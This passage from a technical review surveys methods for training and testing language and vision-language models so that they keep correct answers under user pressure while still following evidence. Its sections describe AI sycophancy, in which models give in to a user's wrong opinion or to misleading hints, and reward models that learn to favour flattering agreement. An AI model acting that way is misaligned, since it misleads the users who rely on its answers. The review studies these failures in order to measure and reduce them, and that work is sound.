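Most of the methods so far train a model to change its answer when the evidence changes, but reducing sycophancy requires training it to keep its answer when the user adds only an opinion. If a user insists that the green banana is yellow, for example, the model should still answer green. A loss that rewarded the model for answering differently with and without that opinion would teach it to give in to the user.

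Rewarding dependence on the photograph does not solve the problem either. Suppose the model gives "green" a probability of 0.9 with the photograph and 0.05 with a blank picture, an input contrast of 2.89. When the user adds the opinion, these probabilities fall to 0.3 and 0.0167. If the remaining probability goes to "yellow", the model now usually gives the wrong answer, but the contrast is still 2.89 because the opinion divided both probabilities by three.

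### Sensitivity to evidence and invariance to pressure

Mohsin, Bilal and colleagues (2026), in *Pressure, What Pressure?*, define the two aims separately. Let $q$ be a question, $c$ and $c'$ two passages that support opposite answers, and $u$ a remark that presses for one answer without giving evidence. A model is pressure-independent if

$$\pi(\cdot \mid u, c, q) = \pi(\cdot \mid c, q)$$

and evidence-responsive if

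$$\pi(\cdot \mid u, c, q) \neq \pi(\cdot \mid u, c', q)$$

A model that always answers from its prior meets the first condition but fails the second. A model that follows the passage until someone objects may fail the first and meet the second. The second condition is also weak because it requires only that the answers differ, so a model can meet it, or have a high input contrast, without getting either answer right.

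The first condition requires deciding which remarks count as pressure. Mohsin and colleagues count a user's explanation of how the body processes a drug as evidence, and a remark like "As a doctor, you should agree with me" as pressure. The line is less clear in practice, because doctors are more likely than other people to be right about drugs.

### Training for the same answer

Consistency training aims at invariance. Irpan, Turner and colleagues (2025), in *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks*, tested two versions. The first, bias-augmented consistency training (BCT), comes from earlier work and has three steps:

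1. The model answers a multiple-choice question in its plain form.
2. A program adds a remark in which the user favours a wrong option, such as "I like answer A, but what do you think?"
3. Supervised training teaches the model to give its original answer to the new prompt.

Let $x$ be the plain prompt, $x^u$ the prompt with the opinion, and $\pi_0$ the model before training. The average loss is

$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_0(\cdot \mid x)}\big[-\log \pi_\theta(y \mid x^u)\big] = H\big[\pi_0(\cdot \mid x)\big] + D_{\text{KL}}\big[\pi_0(\cdot \mid x)\,\|\,\pi_\theta(\cdot \mid x^u)\big]$$

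The entropy $H$ does not change during training, so BCT lowers the divergence between the model's original answers to the plain prompt and its new answers to the prompt with the opinion. PAPO raises the same kind of divergence between the model's answers with true and masked pictures. The mathematics is nearly the same, but BCT has the opposite sign because the added opinion should not affect the answer.

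The second version, activation consistency training (ACT), compares the model's internal activations instead of its answers. It penalizes the squared difference between the two prompts' activations on the tokens they share at the end. In a preliminary test that supported the idea, Irpan and colleagues copied the activations from the plain prompt into a run on the prompt with the opinion. The small model Gemma 2 2B then avoided the user's wrong answer in 86% of cases, up from 49%.

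The table shows how often trained models avoided the wrong answer the user suggested. The last column gives accuracy on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test, when the user suggests no answer.

| | Gemma 2 2B | Gemma 3 27B | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Gemini 2.5 Flash, MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 48.9% | 67.8% | 86.0% | 90.3% |
| BCT | 61.7% | 79.5% | 89.2% | 89.1% |
| ACT | 64.0% | 80.1% | 86.7% | 87.8% |
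| DPO | 72.0% | 72.5% | 73.0% | 89.6% |
| Supervised training on GPT-3.5's answers | 61.8% | 73.0% | 81.4% | 66.4% |

BCT helped all three models, though it had little left to correct in Gemini. DPO trained the models to prefer the answer to the plain prompt over the answer to the prompt with the opinion. It did best on the smallest model but made Gemini considerably more sycophantic. This may be because Gemini usually answered both prompts correctly, so many of the rejected responses would have been correct.

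BCT needs no labelled answers, but it preserves the model's mistakes. Irpan and colleagues acknowledge that BCT could teach a model to ignore too much. Their sycophancy test cannot detect this, because the user's suggestion is always wrong and a model that disregarded every suggestion would get a perfect score.

### Rewards that do not depend on flattery

A reward model can also learn to favour agreement if people prefer responses that agree with them. In *Beyond Reward Hacking*, Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2025) want the reward to be counterfactually invariant, so that it would stay the same if an irrelevant feature of the response changed. Creating responses that differ only in that feature is hard, so they enforce the weaker condition that the reward is statistically independent of the feature. They train their causal reward model with a penalty for any difference between the reward distributions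 of responses with and without the feature.

To test this, they built a dataset in which the preferred response began with "Yes, you are right." in 80% of pairs and the rejected response did so in the other 20%. They then trained a Llama-3 8B model with each reward model and sampled 50 responses to each test prompt. With an ordinary reward model, all 50 responses contained the phrase for 92.67% of prompts. The penalty reduced this to 62.64%, or to 19.78% when it compared preferred responses only with each other and rejected responses only with each other.

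The separate comparisons probably work better because the phrase is correlated with quality in these data. A perfect reward model that gave good responses 1 and bad ones 0 would give an average of 0.8 to responses with the phrase and 0.2 to those without it. The simple penalty would penalize this gap even though it is correct, while the separate comparisons would not. In a different test, on film reviews, however, the separate comparisons lowered average accuracy by about 15 points, while the simple penalty raised it by about 14.

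The result provides little evidence about whether the model agrees with false claims. In the prompt template, the user suggests the correct answer and adds "but I'm really not sure", so the reply "Yes, you are right" is true. Wang and colleagues showed that the penalty can remove a verbal habit, but not that the model would contradict a user who was wrong.

The penalty also works only for features that the developer names in advance. Yang, Yang and colleagues (2026) avoid this in *Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF* by splitting the reward model's internal representation in two. One part predicts the reward, and adversarial training removes information about the reward from the other. They report less sensitivity to length and sycophantic phrasing. Crome, the reward model of Srivastava and colleagues, doesn't need a list of features either. It uses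 edits to quality to train sensitivity and ties to train invariance.

### Rewarding both behaviours

Mohsin and colleagues train the language model itself for both aims. They wrote 800 groups of prompts on mathematics, physics, politics and matters of opinion. Each group has one question, two opposing passages and three levels of pressure, in which increasingly authoritative people assert the same opinion. One of the passages contradicts that opinion, so when the model is given that passage, it must follow the evidence despite the pressure.

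The model first answers from each passage without pressure to provide a baseline. GRPO training then adds pressure to the prompt and rewards responses that agree with the baseline for the same passage. Other reward terms favor adopting the passage's position when the pressure opposes it, and penalize hedging or endorsing the asserted opinion. Because the baseline changes with the passage, a model can't earn the full reward by keeping the same position whatever the passage says.

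Removing one reward term at a time showed that resisting pressure and responding to evidence depend on different terms. On Llama-3.1-8B, removing the pressure term raised the average contradiction between answers under weak and strong pressure from 0.03 to 0.15, but barely changed how much answers to opposing passages differed. Removing the position term reduced that difference from 0.42 to 0.24 and left resistance to pressure almost unchanged.

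These scores come from the same language-inference model that supplied the rewards, so they may overstate how well the method works. The untrained Llama already scored 0.03 for contradiction under pressure. A supervised warm-up raised this to 0.14, and reinforcement learning only brought it back down.

SycophancyEval, a separate test, gives better evidence. It uses a different form of pressure from the one used in training. Before training, five models followed a wrong answer suggested by the user on 69 to 80% of 200 questions. Training lowered the rate by 16 or 17 points for every model, to between 53 and 64%, but all five still followed the user on more than half of the questions.

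### Four contexts for one question

A test of selective trust needs good hints as well as bad ones. Sun, Chow and colleagues (2026) built such a test, MIST, in *Learning When to Trust via Selective Context Preference Optimization*. It contains 1,000 questions, each in four versions. One question asks which pack of a product has the lowest price per unit: 8 for $14, 3 for $6 or 24 for $36. The clean version adds no hint. The misleading version cites a solutions file that wrongly marks the 3-pack as the answer, the correct-context version cites one that marks the 24-pack, and the irrelevant version mentions a file that lacks the entry.

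The main measure, SC2W, is the share of a model's correct answers on the clean questions that become wrong when the misleading hint is added. Qwen3-4B, a small open model, answered 945 clean questions correctly, and the hint made 331 of those answers wrong (35.0%). The rate was 10.5% for OpenAI's GPT-5.5, 12.0% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8, 12.9% for Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro and 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed 1.8. Claude Opus 4.7, the previous version, had a rate of 24.6%, about twice that of Opus 4.8.

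Many of these errors are not sycophancy in the usual sense. GPT-5.5 never abandoned a correct answer because of a belief the user expressed, but it did so for 25.5% of questions when the hint came from a retrieved document and 18.3% when it came from an answer key.

The training method, SCOPE, keeps the ordinary DPO loss and changes the data:

1. Find questions that the model answers correctly in the clean version and wrongly in the misleading one.
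2. Use a correct response from the model as the preferred one and its misled response as the rejected one.
3. Attach this pair to all four versions of the question, and train on the four versions equally.

The table compares SCOPE with a written warning that hints may be unreliable, with supervised training on the preferred responses, and with DPO on the misleading versions alone. The middle columns give accuracy.

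| | Clean | Misleading hint | Correct hint | Irrelevant text | SC2W |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 94.5% | 62.5% | 98.1% | 92.6% | 35.0% |
| with warning | 92.8% | 80.2% | 96.5% | 94.0% | 18.3% |
| with supervised training | 93.4% | 81.0% | 96.7% | 92.8% | 17.4% |
| with misleading-only DPO | 91.7% | 80.5% | 95.4% | 92.5% | 19.1% |
| with SCOPE | 95.0% | 80.7% | 98.1% | 94.3% | 16.3% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 69.5% | 54.4% | 78.5% | 69.3% | 31.5% |
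| with warning | 69.0% | 62.0% | 77.2% | 71.1% | 21.6% |
| with supervised training | 67.5% | 61.7% | 73.5% | 68.7% | 20.4% |
| with misleading-only DPO | 70.9% | 63.3% | 56.4% | 70.6% | 23.3% |
| with SCOPE | 72.0% | 63.1% | 80.0% | 71.6% | 20.6% |

SCOPE cut SC2W by more than half on Qwen and by about a third on Llama, without lowering accuracy in any of the other versions. The written warning achieved about nine-tenths of that reduction on both models, so SCOPE's main advantage is avoiding the warning's small losses elsewhere.

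Training on misleading hints alone lowered Llama's accuracy with a correct hint from 78.5% to 56.4%, well below the 70.9% it scored with no hint. If Llama had learned to ignore hints, it would have scored about the same with and without one, so it had apparently learned to avoid whatever answer the hint gave. Doing so lowers the loss because the hint supports the rejected response in every misleading example. SCOPE's correct-hint examples penalize this behavior because the hint supports the preferred response in them. The same misleading-hint training harmed Qwen much less.

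However, SCOPE prefers the same correct response in all four versions and never requires an answer to change, so a model could satisfy the loss by ignoring everything except the question. In practice, training largely preserved the use of good hints. A correct hint raised Llama's accuracy by 8.0 points after training, compared with 9.0 before. But the loss gives a model no incentive to use hints that it would otherwise ignore.

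MIST also matches the correct and misleading hints in style, source and apparent confidence. The model can therefore tell them apart only by working out the answer, which doesn't help on questions it cannot solve.

The improvement hardly carried over to a separate sycophancy test of 300 questions. The share of answers that followed the user's bias stayed at 18.0% for Qwen and fell from 14.3% to 14.0% for Llama, although Qwen's accuracy rose from 57.0% to 60.3%.

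### When the source may know better

Sometimes the person who disagrees is right, and the model should change its answer. *Resist, Update, Reject* (Yang and Yeung, 2026) tests three behaviours on questions with two possible answers. A model should keep its answer under social pressure alone, change it when a reliable source disagrees, and keep it when the disagreeing source is right only half the time and so gives no information.

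They first trained Qwen2.5-7B on preference pairs for resisting pressure and for updating on testimony, and varied the weight on updating. The table gives the share of cases in which the model behaved correctly.

| Weight on updating | Follows reliable source | Rejects useless source | Resists pressure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 85% | 68% |
| 0.25 | 25% | 82% | 65% |
| 0.5 | 54% | 30% | 56% |
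| 1 | 83% | 3% | 36% |
| 2 | 97% | 0% | 31% |
| No training | 67% | 52% | 16% |

Raising the weight moved the model from tending to resist both good evidence and pressure to tending to accept both, and no setting made it good at telling them apart. The untrained model distinguished them better than most of the trained models did, though it rarely resisted pressure.

The failure occurs because the labels depend on whether the other party merely insists or offers testimony, but not on whether the testimony is reliable. The loss therefore doesn't favour a model that follows only reliable testimony over one that follows all testimony. Changing the weight changes how much the model defers, but it can't add the missing information about reliability. Yang and Yeung present the trade-off as an experimental finding, not a theorem.

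### A threshold for changing the answer

Their remedy is to make the correct label depend on reliability. In a new set of examples, a source contradicts the model and states the probability $r$ that it is right. The model's confidence in its own answer is $p$, which the researchers control through the cues in the question. If the source's errors are independent of those cues, Bayes' rule gives the odds that the model's original answer is correct:

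$$\frac{p}{1-p} \times \frac{1-r}{r}$$

The odds fall below 1 exactly when $r > p$, so the model should change its answer only if the source's reliability exceeds the model's confidence.

Suppose the model is 80% confident in its answer and the source, which is right 75% of the time, disagrees. The odds that the model's answer is correct are then $4 \times \tfrac{1}{3}$, or about 1.33, which is a 57% chance. The model should keep its answer, but much less confidently. If the source is right 90% of the time, the odds are $4 \times \tfrac{1}{9}$, or about 0.44, and the chance falls to 31%, so the model should change its answer. The calculation is the same as for weighing a passage against a model's memory, and following a false source does the same harm as following a false document.

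No fixed cut-off for $r$ can solve these examples, because a source with a reliability of 0.75 should change a model's answer if the model is 70% confident but not if it is 80% confident. The next table shows the share of correct decisions for Qwen2.5-7B. IPO is a preference method like DPO but with a different loss.

| Method | Correct decisions |
|---|---|
| No training | 0.64 |
| Rule stated in the prompt | 0.72 |
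| DPO | 0.84 |
| IPO | 0.86 |
| DPO, with "keep" and "change" examples on different questions | 0.80 |
| Supervised imitation of the correct answers | 0.50 |

When the models trained with DPO were more confident, it took a more reliable source to change their answers, but the difference was too small. Averaged over three training runs, the reliability at which they changed their answers half the time rose from 0.75 at a confidence of 0.6 to 0.89 at a confidence of 0.9, when it should have risen from 0.6 to 0.9. The models therefore kept their answers too often when their confidence was low, and about as often as they should when it was high.

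The skill transferred unevenly. Accuracy was 0.81 when the source gave its reliability as a percentage instead of a decimal, 0.66 when the reliability value had not appeared in training, and 0.43 when the source used phrases such as "3 of 4 comparable cases". The same training brought Llama-3.1-8B to 0.87.

A more serious weakness is that the model relies on the source's claims about its own reliability. When Yang and Yeung added an independent audit that contradicted the source's claim, the trained model followed the audit in 25% of cases, compared with 46% for the untrained model. Training had made the model easier to mislead with a false claim of reliability, which a user who wants agreement can easily make.

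### Why matching mattered in only one study

Both studies tested whether training needs matched examples, with opposite results. In Sun and colleagues' test on Qwen3-4B, SC2W was 16.3% with SCOPE's matched pairs and 23.6% with unmatched and random ones. In Yang and Yeung's comparison, accuracy was 0.85 with matched examples and 0.80 when the "keep" and "change" examples used different questions.

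DPO computes its loss separately for each pair, so it never directly compares two versions of a question. Matching can help only by changing which features predict the preferred response across the whole dataset. If one kind of question usually comes with misleading hints, a model can learn to react to the question instead of the hint, as happened when researchers trained Llama to decline single-hop questions and answer multi-hop ones. Matched versions rule out this shortcut. Yang and Yeung largely ruled it out by keeping the mix of reliabilities and correct actions about the same in the unmatched data. Random pairing in SCOPE may not have preserved that balance. The tasks also differ, since a stated reliability is an explicit cue and MIST has none.

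The results on imitation also differ. Supervised training worked almost as well as SCOPE on MIST, and BCT consists entirely of imitation, but imitation failed to teach the threshold. Imitation may be enough when the right answer stays the same but not when the model must weigh two quantities. It can still teach some kinds of sensitivity, though, since supervised training on edited reviews and passages taught models to change their answers with the evidence.

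### Input contrasts and sycophancy

None of these studies trained a model to increase an input contrast and then measured whether it gave in to users less often. The closest evidence is mDPO's gain on false-premise questions, but it rests on about a dozen questions, and a question with a false premise differs from a user's disagreement with a correct answer.

The most direct test of using a contrast to reduce sycophancy applies it during decoding, not training. In *Sycophancy in Vision-Language Models*, Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2024) added misleading remarks to questions about images, such as "It seems like there isn't" after a question about a dog that is in the picture. Their method uses a language model to rewrite the question without the remark, then runs the vision-language model on both versions and applies contrastive decoding, subtracting the scores for the leading question from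 those for the neutral one.

On the hardest POPE questions, the misleading remarks lowered Qwen-VL's accuracy from 82.2% to 49.0%, and the full method raised it to 85.6%. Most of the recovery came from rewriting the question. The F1 score, which combines precision and recall for "Yes" answers, was 10.6 with the remarks and rose to 77.4 with rewriting alone and 84.3 with the full method.

Part of the contrast's gain may come from the design of the test. Setting the strength of the contrast, $\alpha$, to 0 already removes the user's opinion, apart from errors in the rewriting, and any higher value pushes the answer away from what the user suggested. The suggestion was always wrong in these yes-or-no questions, so pushing away from it always pushed towards the right answer. This could explain why accuracy was higher than with the neutral question. The method also samples its answers and applies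 a plausibility constraint, and that constraint alone accounted for most of VCD's gain on POPE under sampling.

Zhao and colleagues also tested remarks that suggested the right answer. Accuracy mostly stayed the same, with some small drops, so pushing the model away from the user's suggestion did little harm. But the method treats helpful and misleading remarks the same way. If a user reports that the camera gives everything a green tint, a rewrite that removes the report also removes evidence that should change the answer.

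## Checking that a better score comes from using the evidence

A benchmark score can rise even if a model uses its evidence no better than before. VCD owed part of its gain on POPE to a shift towards "Yes", and ordinary DPO did about as well on a hallucination test without the images in its training data. Four tests help to show where an improvement comes from:

- **Removal:** measure accuracy again without the evidence, to see how many questions the model can answer from its prior.
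- **Swapping:** replace the evidence with evidence that has a different correct answer, to see whether the model's answers follow it.
- **Probability drop:** measure how much less likely a fixed response becomes without the evidence. This is the input contrast, used as a measurement.
- **Placebo:** repeat the training with a meaningless version of the training signal, to see whether the content of the signal mattered.

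### What models score without images

Current vision-language models can answer many visual questions without the picture. On the multiple-choice questions of *HumanVQA* (2026), accuracy ranged from 57 to 94% with the image and from 49 to 60% without it. OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna scored 88.4% with the image and 54.3% without. *Watch Before You Answer* (2026) reports that Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro correctly answered 58 to 63% of the questions in three video benchmarks without the video. In one task from *Where Do Vision Language Models Fail at 3D Reasoning?* (2026), the answer options had a fixed layout, and the open model Gemma 4 31B scored 100% without images. On other tasks in that study, removing the images lowered models' scores by up to 60 points.

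Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026), in *Mirage*, tested four frontier models from 2025 on six benchmarks and found that they kept 70 to 80% of their accuracy on average without images. This ratio overstates the problem because guessing alone earns some points. Ye and colleagues correct for chance. If $a_{\text{image}}$ and $a_{\text{blind}}$ are the accuracies with and without the image, and $c$ is the accuracy of random guessing, the share that the model retains is

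$$\frac{a_{\text{blind}} - c}{a_{\text{image}} - c}$$

A small Qwen model had almost the same uncorrected retained share on BLINK, a test of visual perception (83%), as on the multiple-choice part of MathVerse, a test of mathematics with diagrams (85%). Its corrected shares were 27% on BLINK and 66% on MathVerse. In Asadi and colleagues' results for MMMU-Pro, a university-level test with four answer options per question, GPT-5.1 scored 47.9% without images and 76.0% with them, so its retained share is 63% uncorrected and 45% corrected. MMMU-Pro had already been filtered to remove questions that text-only models could answer.

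A high score without images shows that the questions contain clues to their answers, but the model may still use an image when it has one. Asadi and colleagues showed how strong these clues can be by training a text-only model with 3 billion parameters on questions about chest X-rays, without the X-rays. On unseen questions from the same benchmark, it outperformed the frontier vision-language models and beat radiologists by more than 10% on average.

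The wording of the prompt also affects the result. GPT-5.1 scored lower when the prompt said that the image was missing and asked for a guess than when it contained only the question. Without such a warning, the models that Asadi and colleagues tested described a nonexistent image for more than 60% of questions on average. A model that instead points out the missing image gets no credit, so a low score without images doesn't necessarily mean that the model relies on them.

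Testing a model without the image also cannot show how it improved. The 3B model that Ye and colleagues trained on grey images gained 12.5 points on geometry problems with real images, but only 1.4 when the test images were grey too. The gain depended on real images in the test, even though the model had seen none in training. Only a comparison with a model trained without images can show whether a model learned from the images in its training.

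### Filtering out questions that do not need the image

Benchmark makers have responded by removing questions that models can answer without seeing the images. Yuan, Ruan and colleagues (2026), in *MMGist*, gave five models 23,250 questions from 18 benchmarks without the images, eight times each. The models correctly answered 66.7% of the questions about diagrams in AI2D and 51.2% of those in MMMU, the predecessor of MMMU-Pro. Yuan and colleagues removed the 40.7% of questions with an average accuracy above 50%, or above 80% for yes-or-no questions. They then removed questions that were too easy or faulty, leaving 7,262. The average score of 27 models fell by 20.3%, but their ranking hardly changed (rank correlation 0.98).

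Asadi and colleagues use a stricter filter, B-Clean, which removes every question that any of the compared models answers correctly without the image. With three models, it left only 23 to 26% of the questions in each of three benchmarks. GPT-5.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro swapped ranks on two of these benchmarks. On one, they had been 0.4 points apart. On the other, MMMU-Pro, GPT-5.1 had led by 8 points before filtering, and Gemini led by only about five questions afterward.

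B-Clean also discards many good questions by chance. If three models guessed independently among five options, at least one would be right 49% of the time, so the filter would remove about half of the questions that require the image. The remaining questions tend to have wording that suggests a wrong answer. This may be why GPT-5.1 scored 15.4% on the filtered version of MicroVQA, a five-option test about microscope images, where guessing would give 20%.

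Asking each question several times reduces the role of luck. *CaptionQA* (2025) puts each question to a text-only model ten times with the options in random order, and discards the question if the model does noticeably better than chance. But the model is told in the prompt that it cannot see the image. Being told this lowered GPT-5.1's scores in Asadi and colleagues' test, so *CaptionQA* may keep some questions that do not need the image. *Failing to See or Failing to Know?* (2026) leaves out yes-or-no questions and drops any question that a model answers correctly when shown a white canvas.

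Rewriting the questions can work better than filtering them. In *Do Vision-Language Models See or Guess?* (2026), six open models answered 40 to 69% of the basic questions correctly with the image and only 5 to 9% without it.

### Swapping the evidence

Swapping the evidence tests more directly whether answers follow it. Ye and colleagues, like Goyal and colleagues, count a minimal pair only if the model answers correctly for both images, so a model that ignores the images scores zero. They also include pairs in which the image changes but the answer doesn't, to catch models that react to irrelevant changes. The four matched contexts in Sun and colleagues' MIST serve a similar purpose for text.

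The altered evidence must not contain signs of the alteration. *From Knowing to Abstaining* (2026) examined benchmarks that mix answerable questions with unanswerable ones made by masking or mismatching images. In one, a simple classifier that received only the image separated the two kinds perfectly (an AUC of 1), because masking had left visible traces. In another, which used randomly mismatched images, the AUC was 0.84. On a new dataset designed to avoid such clues, it was 0.47, about chance. Training a classifier on the image or the question alone is therefore a useful check before trusting a swap test.

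With documents, a high score after swapping shows only that the model follows what it reads, not that it should.

### Measuring the drop in probability

Researchers in machine translation used the probability drop as a measurement before others trained models to increase it. A translator often needs earlier sentences to choose the right word. For example, "it" becomes "sie" in German if it refers to a church, because *Kirche* is feminine. Fernandes, Yin and colleagues (2021), in *Measuring and Increasing Context Usage in Context-Aware Machine Translation*, measured how much models use those sentences. For source sentences $x_i$, correct translations $y_i$ and preceding sentences $C_i$, their measure is

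$$\text{CXMI} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\big[\log \pi(y_i \mid x_i, C_i) - \log \pi(y_i \mid x_i)\big]$$

CXMI stands for conditional cross-mutual information. It is the average input contrast of the correct translation, where the altered input leaves out the preceding sentences. Fernandes and colleagues trained one model to translate both with and without context, so that an input without context would not be unfamiliar. *When Does Translation Require Context?* (2021) extends the measure to single sentences and words.

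The measure agrees only partly with accuracy. On a large test of pronouns, the correlation between a sentence's score and whether context turned a wrong choice into a right one was about 0.37. On two smaller tests, the correlations were 0.32 and 0.21.

Fernandes and colleagues then hid random words of the current sentence during training, which made the preceding sentences more useful. CXMI, translation quality and pronoun accuracy all rose. The training did not reward CXMI directly, so its rise is evidence that the model relied more on the preceding sentences.

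The same rise means much less after training with the conditional preference loss or PAPO, because both reward a larger difference in how the model responds to the two inputs. A model can produce that difference merely by recognizing the altered input. *To See or To Please* notes that even a truthful refusal to describe a blank image raises the divergence.

Reporting the log-probability under the true input separately would expose a model like model B in the earlier example. Measuring the drop with a kind of alteration that the training did not use helps too. *Same Answer, Different Evidence* (2026) also recommends hiding only the regions that a response relies on, since removing the whole image measures only overall dependence on the image.

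The next table is an invented example of how the measurements can disagree. Three models answer the same questions about photographs. In the swapped photographs, an unusual answer is correct. The last row gives the average fall in the log-probability of the correct answer when noise covers the original photograph.

| Invented figures | Model C | Model D | Model E |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, original photographs | 92% | 86% | 80% |
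| Accuracy, swapped photographs | 35% | 78% | 60% |
| Probability drop | 0.3 | 1.6 | 4.0 |

A different model leads in each row. Model C has strong priors, which are usually right for the original photographs and wrong for the swapped ones. Model E trained on noised images and gives the correct answer almost no probability when it detects noise, but it reads clean photographs less well than model D. Model D is the best choice for someone who needs answers that follow the photograph, although it leads on only one measurement.

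### A placebo for visual grounding

*A negative case analysis of visual grounding methods for VQA* (Shrestha, Kafle and Kanan, 2020) reports the best-known placebo test in this field. It examines HINT and SCR, two methods that train a question-answering model to base its answers on the parts of an image that people consider relevant. Both had raised accuracy by 8 to 10 points on VQA-CP, a test on which models that rely on their priors do badly.

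Shrestha and colleagues repeated the training with meaningless regions. In one version, the model had to use the regions that people considered least relevant. In others, the regions were random and either stayed fixed or changed with every pass through the data.

| Regions used in training | HINT, test accuracy | SCR, test accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 40.1% | 40.1% |
| Relevant | 48.2% | 49.1% |
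| Irrelevant | 48.0% | 49.2% |
| Random, fixed | 48.1% | 49.1% |
| Random, changing | 48.1% | 49.2% |

The placebos worked just as well, so the gains did not come from using the right image regions. Shrestha and colleagues argue that any such interference with training makes the model rely less on its priors, which helps on VQA-CP. Accuracy on the training data fell from 84.0% to about 75% with both methods. On VQA v2, an ordinary dataset where the priors still hold, test accuracy fell from 64.4% to 61.3%. They also tried a penalty that pushes the score of every answer, right or wrong, towards zero. With this penalty applied to only 1% of the training data, the model reached 48.9% on VQA-CP without any information about regions.

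The relevant regions had a slight effect on which regions the models relied on. But for 70% of HINT's correct answers and 80% of SCR's, the most influential region was not among the three most relevant ones.

A later reply, *Uncovering the Full Potential of Visual Grounding Methods in VQA* (2024), argues that such tests hide the benefits of grounding. These models receive a list of detected objects instead of the full image, and the detector often misses the important one. In the reply's experiments on another dataset, only about 27% of test questions came with all the visual information needed to answer them. The objection does not refute the placebo result, but grounding might still help models with better input.

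### Placebos for newer methods

No published study appears to have run this kind of placebo test on a preference loss that compares images. The ablations of mDPO, MFPO, CHiP and IRIS removed the image loss, which also removes any general effect of the extra training signal. A placebo would keep the loss but make it irrelevant to the response, for example by comparing the probability of "The banana is green" under a photograph of a bicycle with its probability under a noised copy of that photograph. The model could still learn to detect noise, but not whether the response fits the picture. If hallucination fell as much as with the real loss, the benefit would not come from matching responses to images. Bendre and colleagues ran a similar test for decoding by replacing the contrast with random noise.

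The closest test in reinforcement learning examines a reward for attention rather than a contrast between inputs. *Reward Design for Physical Reasoning in Vision-Language Models* (Lilienthal, Mukherjee and Horawalavithana, 2026) rewarded a model for directing its attention to the non-white parts of physics diagrams. For the 7-billion-parameter Molmo 2, adding this reward to the rewards for format and correct answers raised average accuracy from 10.7% to 11.5%. Rewarding attention to random regions instead gave accuracies between 11.4% and 12.1%, so the choice of regions made no clear difference.

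Lilienthal and colleagues also added noise to the attention values before computing the reward, and accuracy dropped to between 4.8 and 6.6%. They conclude that the benefit depends on the model's actual attention. But accuracy was 10.7% without any attention reward, so these results mainly show that a noisy reward lowers accuracy.

PAPO has not had a placebo test, but Wang and colleagues compared it with NoisyRollout, which gives the model moderately altered images during training without rewarding a contrast. On the 3B model, NoisyRollout raised average accuracy 2.7 points above GRPO's, while PAPO raised it 2.0 points. Much of PAPO's gain could therefore come from exposure to altered images. Combining the two methods raised accuracy 4.0 points above GRPO's, which suggests that the contrast adds a benefit beyond that exposure.

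Reinforcement learning needs such controls because even random rewards can improve a model. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) trained two versions of the text model OLMo-2 on identical responses with identical random rewards, and one gained more on average than the other. A placebo result from one model therefore may not apply to another. *Are Human-Aligned Models Models of Humans?* (2026), which does not study the use of evidence, builds a control for preference training by randomly reassigning the preference weights among responses to the same prompt. The model learned more about human preferences from the real weights than from any of the 40 random versions.

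### Side effects to record

A model can also make fewer errors by describing less or refusing more, so evaluators should report its hallucination rate together with its coverage and the share of answerable questions it declines.

General ability can also decline. *DA-DPO* (2026) reports that preference training reduces hallucination with some loss of general performance, and that accounting for each pair's difficulty limits this loss on most benchmarks. Similarly, when Ye and colleagues trained a model only on paired plots, its score on ordinary questions about images fell from 50.9% to 41.9%. When plots made up a third of the training data, the model scored 51.9% on those questions and kept more than 80% of the gain on the hardest plots.

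Training a model to depend on images could also make it attend to irrelevant ones. Wang and colleagues tested for this by adding images of pure noise to text-only questions, and PAPO did as well as the baseline or better.

It is unclear whether any frontier developer trains its models on input contrasts. In its system card for Claude Sonnet 5, Anthropic reports much less hallucination and sycophancy than in Sonnet 4.6, but slightly more "wet blanket" replies, which are too discouraging, dismissive or moralizing. Anthropic also reports that Claude Mythos 5.1 is less likely than earlier models to hallucinate inputs. Many kinds of training could produce these results.
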